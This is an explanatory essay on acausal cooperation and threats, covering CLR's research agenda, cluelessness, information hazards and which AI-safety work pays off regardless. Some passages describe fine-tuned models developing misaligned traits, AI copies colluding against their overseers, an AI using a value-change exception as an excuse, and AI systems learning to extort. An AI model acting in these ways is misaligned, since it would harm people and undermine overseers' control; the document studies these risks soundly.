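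*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) in 2020, aims to cover topics that are especially important for s-risks but also valuable to people with other concerns. According to CLR's *Research*, the agenda still influences CLR's priorities, especially its work on safe Pareto improvements.

CLR took ECL more seriously for a time. In its appeal for 2023, it called acausal interactions possibly a crucial consideration for people who want to improve the long-term future. Most of its research was about AI conflict, but the researcher Emery Cooper had spent much of the previous year studying what ECL implies for choosing between causes. CLR also argued that if everyone should maximize a compromise between the values of many distant agents, it becomes much more important that AI systems cooperate well with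 agents whose values differ from theirs, even when those systems do what their developers intended.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) writes in its *Overview* of its ECL work that ECL is "not currently one of our research priorities". It doesn't explain the change there, so the change is only weak evidence that anyone at CLR came to reject the argument. Part of the work also moved elsewhere with the people doing it, since the Manifund appeal was mainly for Cooper's salary.

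Most current work at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) falls under two agendas. One is DiGiovanni's agenda on safe Pareto improvements. CLR describes the other, on "model personas", as studying how language models acquire malicious traits such as spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. CLR still does some work on acausal questions. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it reported summarising its earlier work on an "overseer's manual" for preventing serious mistakes in acausal trade. It was seeking $400,000 for 2026, partly to hire someone whose duties would include coordinating acausal safety researchers.

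Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen, who planned to work at Redwood Research, claimed in their Manifund appeal that if humans keep control of AI, handling acausal interactions badly could lose all of humanity's resources, while handling them well could multiply the value it creates. They also thought the work could not be left to future researchers with AI assistants, because early AI systems might settle which decision theory their successors follow.

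Thomas Larsen, who funded the project, thought it very promising and had heard only good things about the team. But he worried that they might make no progress, and he wasn't sure that any progress would be good on balance. He added that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, did not fund this kind of work. Nguyen eventually withdrew $80,050 for the project from five donations, a small sum even next to CLR's modest target.

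### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Many people refuse to let a tiny probability of an enormous outcome decide what they do. One reply is that many weak correlations add up, but this helps only if the chances are mostly independent. Doubts about decision theory or cosmology are not independent, because they apply to all the correlations at once.

The probability depends on the idea. Suppose someone gives 50 percent to the universe being large enough, 30 percent to the correct decision theory taking correlations into account, and 10 percent to her decisions being good enough evidence about agents with other values. If these are independent, the probability that ECL gives her a reason to act is 1.5 percent, which is higher than the risk of some fires that people insure their houses against.

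An acausal threat requires more conditions. With the same first two probabilities, suppose each of four further conditions has a 10 percent chance: a threatener wants something from an AI on Earth, can predict this AI well enough, expects the AI to comply, and carries out its threat if the AI refuses. The combined probability is 15 in a million. A large universe may contain many potential threateners, so the chance of facing at least one could be much higher. But their chances are not independent, because a target that is hard for one to predict is probably hard for the others too.

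A rule against acting on tiny probabilities would also affect work on ordinary conflict. If 50 researchers together have a 1 percent chance of preventing a catastrophic war, each has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of making the difference. Anyone who adopts the rule has to decide which probabilities are too small to act on, and whether to apply it to the group or to each member. The better reason to favour work on ordinary conflict is the quality of the evidence. People know that wars happen and that negotiators make incompatible demands, whereas the 10 percent figures above come from intuition.

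### Not knowing whether an action helps

The case for acausal work is weaker still if nobody can tell whether it does good or harm. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, which in decisions about the long-term future means having no idea which available action has better consequences overall. One of many examples in acausal research is that teaching AI systems about acausal threats could help them refuse, or could make them better targets. Nick Bostrom has compared deliberation to climbing a ladder on which an action looks good from one rung and bad from the next, with no end in sight.

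Even a modest belief in acausal influence can spread this uncertainty to everything else. A commenter under *ECL potential objections and FAQ* imagines someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she has such influence. If she has it, the expected value of some action lies between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹, and she can't narrow the range. If she doesn't, the action is clearly good, with an expected value of 10²⁰. Its overall expected value then lies between roughly −5 × 10⁴⁹ and 10⁵⁰, because 10²⁰ is far too small to affect the result. The calculation assumes that stakes can be compared between causal and acausal decision theories, so someone who rejects such comparisons may still be able to judge the action good on causal grounds.

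Jim Buhler's 2023 argument against changing priorities because of ECL was also about how little people know. When he later published it, he noted that he had still been keen in 2023 on other speculative projects that relied on seemingly arbitrary best guesses, but had since changed his mind. If this criticism is right, switching from ECL to AI conflict doesn't avoid cluelessness, because work on AI conflict also requires guessing the long-term effects of one's actions.

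One way out is to set aside, or "bracket", the consequences one is clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, develops two versions of this idea. In the first, a person considers only the individuals for whom she can tell which option would be best. In the second, she looks for the largest groups for which she can tell, and does what is best for them. Both versions can rank options in a circle, which the paper treats as the main objection. Distant agents would be natural candidates to set aside, but the paper concludes that bracketing favours helping people in the near term, so it may also count against work on future AI conflict.

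Vinding doubts that people are completely clueless about the total consequences of their actions, but argues that they can reduce suffering even if they are. Suppose someone gives 95 percent of her confidence to a view on which all consequences matter, and 5 percent to a view on which only those she can realistically assess matter. If she is clueless about the total, she has no reason to prefer any action on the first view, so she can follow the second. In one of Vinding's toy models, which discounts the future, nearly all the value she can influence lies within the next 700 years, and in another it lies within 10,000 years. Preventing a war between AI systems this century could matter on the second view if researchers can assess how to do it, but helping agents in unreachable regions almost certainly would not.

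Vinding's *A virtue-based approach to reducing suffering given long-term cluelessness* also offers a reply that does not depend on consequences. It imagines a general whose soldiers are torturing people on a large scale and who could stop them at once. A compassionate general would stop them even with no idea what the long-term effects would be. A compassionate person would also save 1,000 chickens from being boiled alive rather than 10, and would prefer a charity with a good record of preventing suffering to one picked at random.

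This is convincing when someone can see the suffering and knows how to stop it. It is less helpful for choosing between ordinary conflict and acausal threats, because nobody has a record of preventing either kind of catastrophe. A compassionate person may have to care about both and still not know which is more urgent. If anything, Vinding's examples favour helping people and animals who are suffering now.

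### Whether attention does harm

Work on acausal threats could backfire by drawing attention to them, which might frighten people, as Roko's basilisk did, or teach AI systems how to extort. In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch writes that he knows of no powerful information hazard (knowledge that is dangerous to have) about acausal trade that survives clear and careful reasoning. He says this to comfort people, and his opinion deserves some weight because he has proved theorems relevant to whether such trade is feasible. But it is mainly reassuring about people who reason carefully, and an early AI system might not.

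The Manifund team was more cautious and did not plan to publicise its work widely, because it is so esoteric. One possible later project was a policy for how AI systems should respond to questions about acausal interactions without learning or revealing anything harmful. But the team also drafted 10 to 15 blog posts to explain the field. Limiting publicity is compatible with writing these posts if general explanations are fairly safe and detailed models of particular threateners are not. General explanations can help people notice bad arguments, while detailed models would be useful mainly to an agent that intended to make or respond to threats.

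The more certain harm is lost time. A commenter under *Worrying less about acausal extortion* suggests that people stop thinking about the subject when they can't find out more with a feasible amount of effort, even if they haven't reached an answer. That is sensible advice for most people, but it applies less to specialists who have a particular question they can make progress on.

### What is worth doing either way

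Making AI systems less cruel would help whether or not the acausal arguments hold. A sadistic system might cause suffering without any conflict, and a spiteful one might prefer a war to a fair settlement. Such systems would also make acausal threats more readily. CLR is studying whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful in general.

Malicious traits can appear for surprising reasons. In one study on CLR's list, GPT-4.1 was trained to express unpopular tastes in areas such as music and architecture, and it then gave misaligned answers 15.9 percent of the time on unrelated tests. Researchers can reduce such effects by instructing a model to show the unwanted trait during training and omitting the instruction afterwards, but CLR's later work found that similar instructions can still bring the trait back. Research on these traits is valuable under almost any view of decision theory,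 although nobody yet knows how reliable the methods are.

Work against extortion in general is also worthwhile, whether or not these ideas are right. Developers could train AI systems not to threaten harm that would otherwise serve no purpose, and look for ways of bargaining that don't reward such threats. A commenter under *Why are we so complacent about AI hell* called Diffractor's research on threat-resistant bargaining the most important work related to s-risks they had ever seen, though they had not evaluated it thoroughly. The research would be most immediately useful for AI systems in contact with each other, because each can learn which rules the other follows.

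Safe Pareto improvements have a similar appeal. DiGiovanni points out that efforts to reduce conflict can backfire by making an AI demand more, which causes more fights, or demand less, which makes it easier to exploit. The kinds of safe Pareto improvements he favours leave each side's demands unchanged, though they could still give an AI an incentive to demand more from the start.

Some precautions require very little of developers, such as adding an exception to a rule. Developers might strictly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. DiGiovanni notes that if a war killed all humans, this rule would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal to protect what it cared about. He suggests allowing surrogate goals when the AI cannot consult humans. This exception seems worth considering, but developers would have to make sure that the AI could not use it as an excuse for other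 changes.

Reasoning about correlated decisions also has everyday uses. Millions of people may ask copies of the same language model for advice, and a recommendation that is good for one person could be bad if everyone follows it. The Manifund team suggests that a model should account for what would happen if all its copies gave the same answer. This is useful even if no other civilisation exists, because all the users live in the same world.

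The team has since focused on measuring and improving how well language models reason about questions without known answers, such as philosophical ones. They hope these models can assist with acausal research, but better philosophical reasoning could also help with other problems in AI safety. The work is therefore fairly likely to be worthwhile, although a hostile AI could use the same ability to find better threats.

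### What depends on the acausal arguments

Other actions make sense only if particular acausal arguments are correct. The clearest example is making a large sacrifice for the values of distant strangers. Buhler's and DiGiovanni's objections are reason enough not to do this at present.

Acausal trade could also give suffering reducers a reason to prevent human extinction. A commenter under *Why does any particular AI safety work reduce s-risks more* suggests that if humanity survives and reflects carefully on its values, it might use its resources to reduce suffering across the multiverse by trading with distant agents. But humanity could also spread suffering if it survives, so the argument holds only if the trade succeeds and civilisation is fairly compassionate.

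Steering AI systems away from CDT is harder to classify. The Manifund team argues that a system that follows CDT will want its successors to follow it too, and that greater intelligence won't necessarily correct this. Most training in which several AI systems interact also encourages behaviour that fits CDT. The team thinks CDT systems would be easier to exploit acausally and worse at cooperating with both distant agents and agents they can meet.

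Only the claim about agents in contact is independent of the acausal arguments. The claim about exploitation must also be weighed against the protection CDT gives from threats by unreachable agents. The team also expects that some AI companies may deliberately train systems towards CDT to make them easier to control. One plausible reason is that copies of such a system would be less inclined to cooperate with each other against their overseers. The team believes companies could do this for particular systems without settling the decision theory of all AI. Until someone shows which of these effects is largest, suffering reducers have better reason to fund research on the question than to push AI developers towards either theory.
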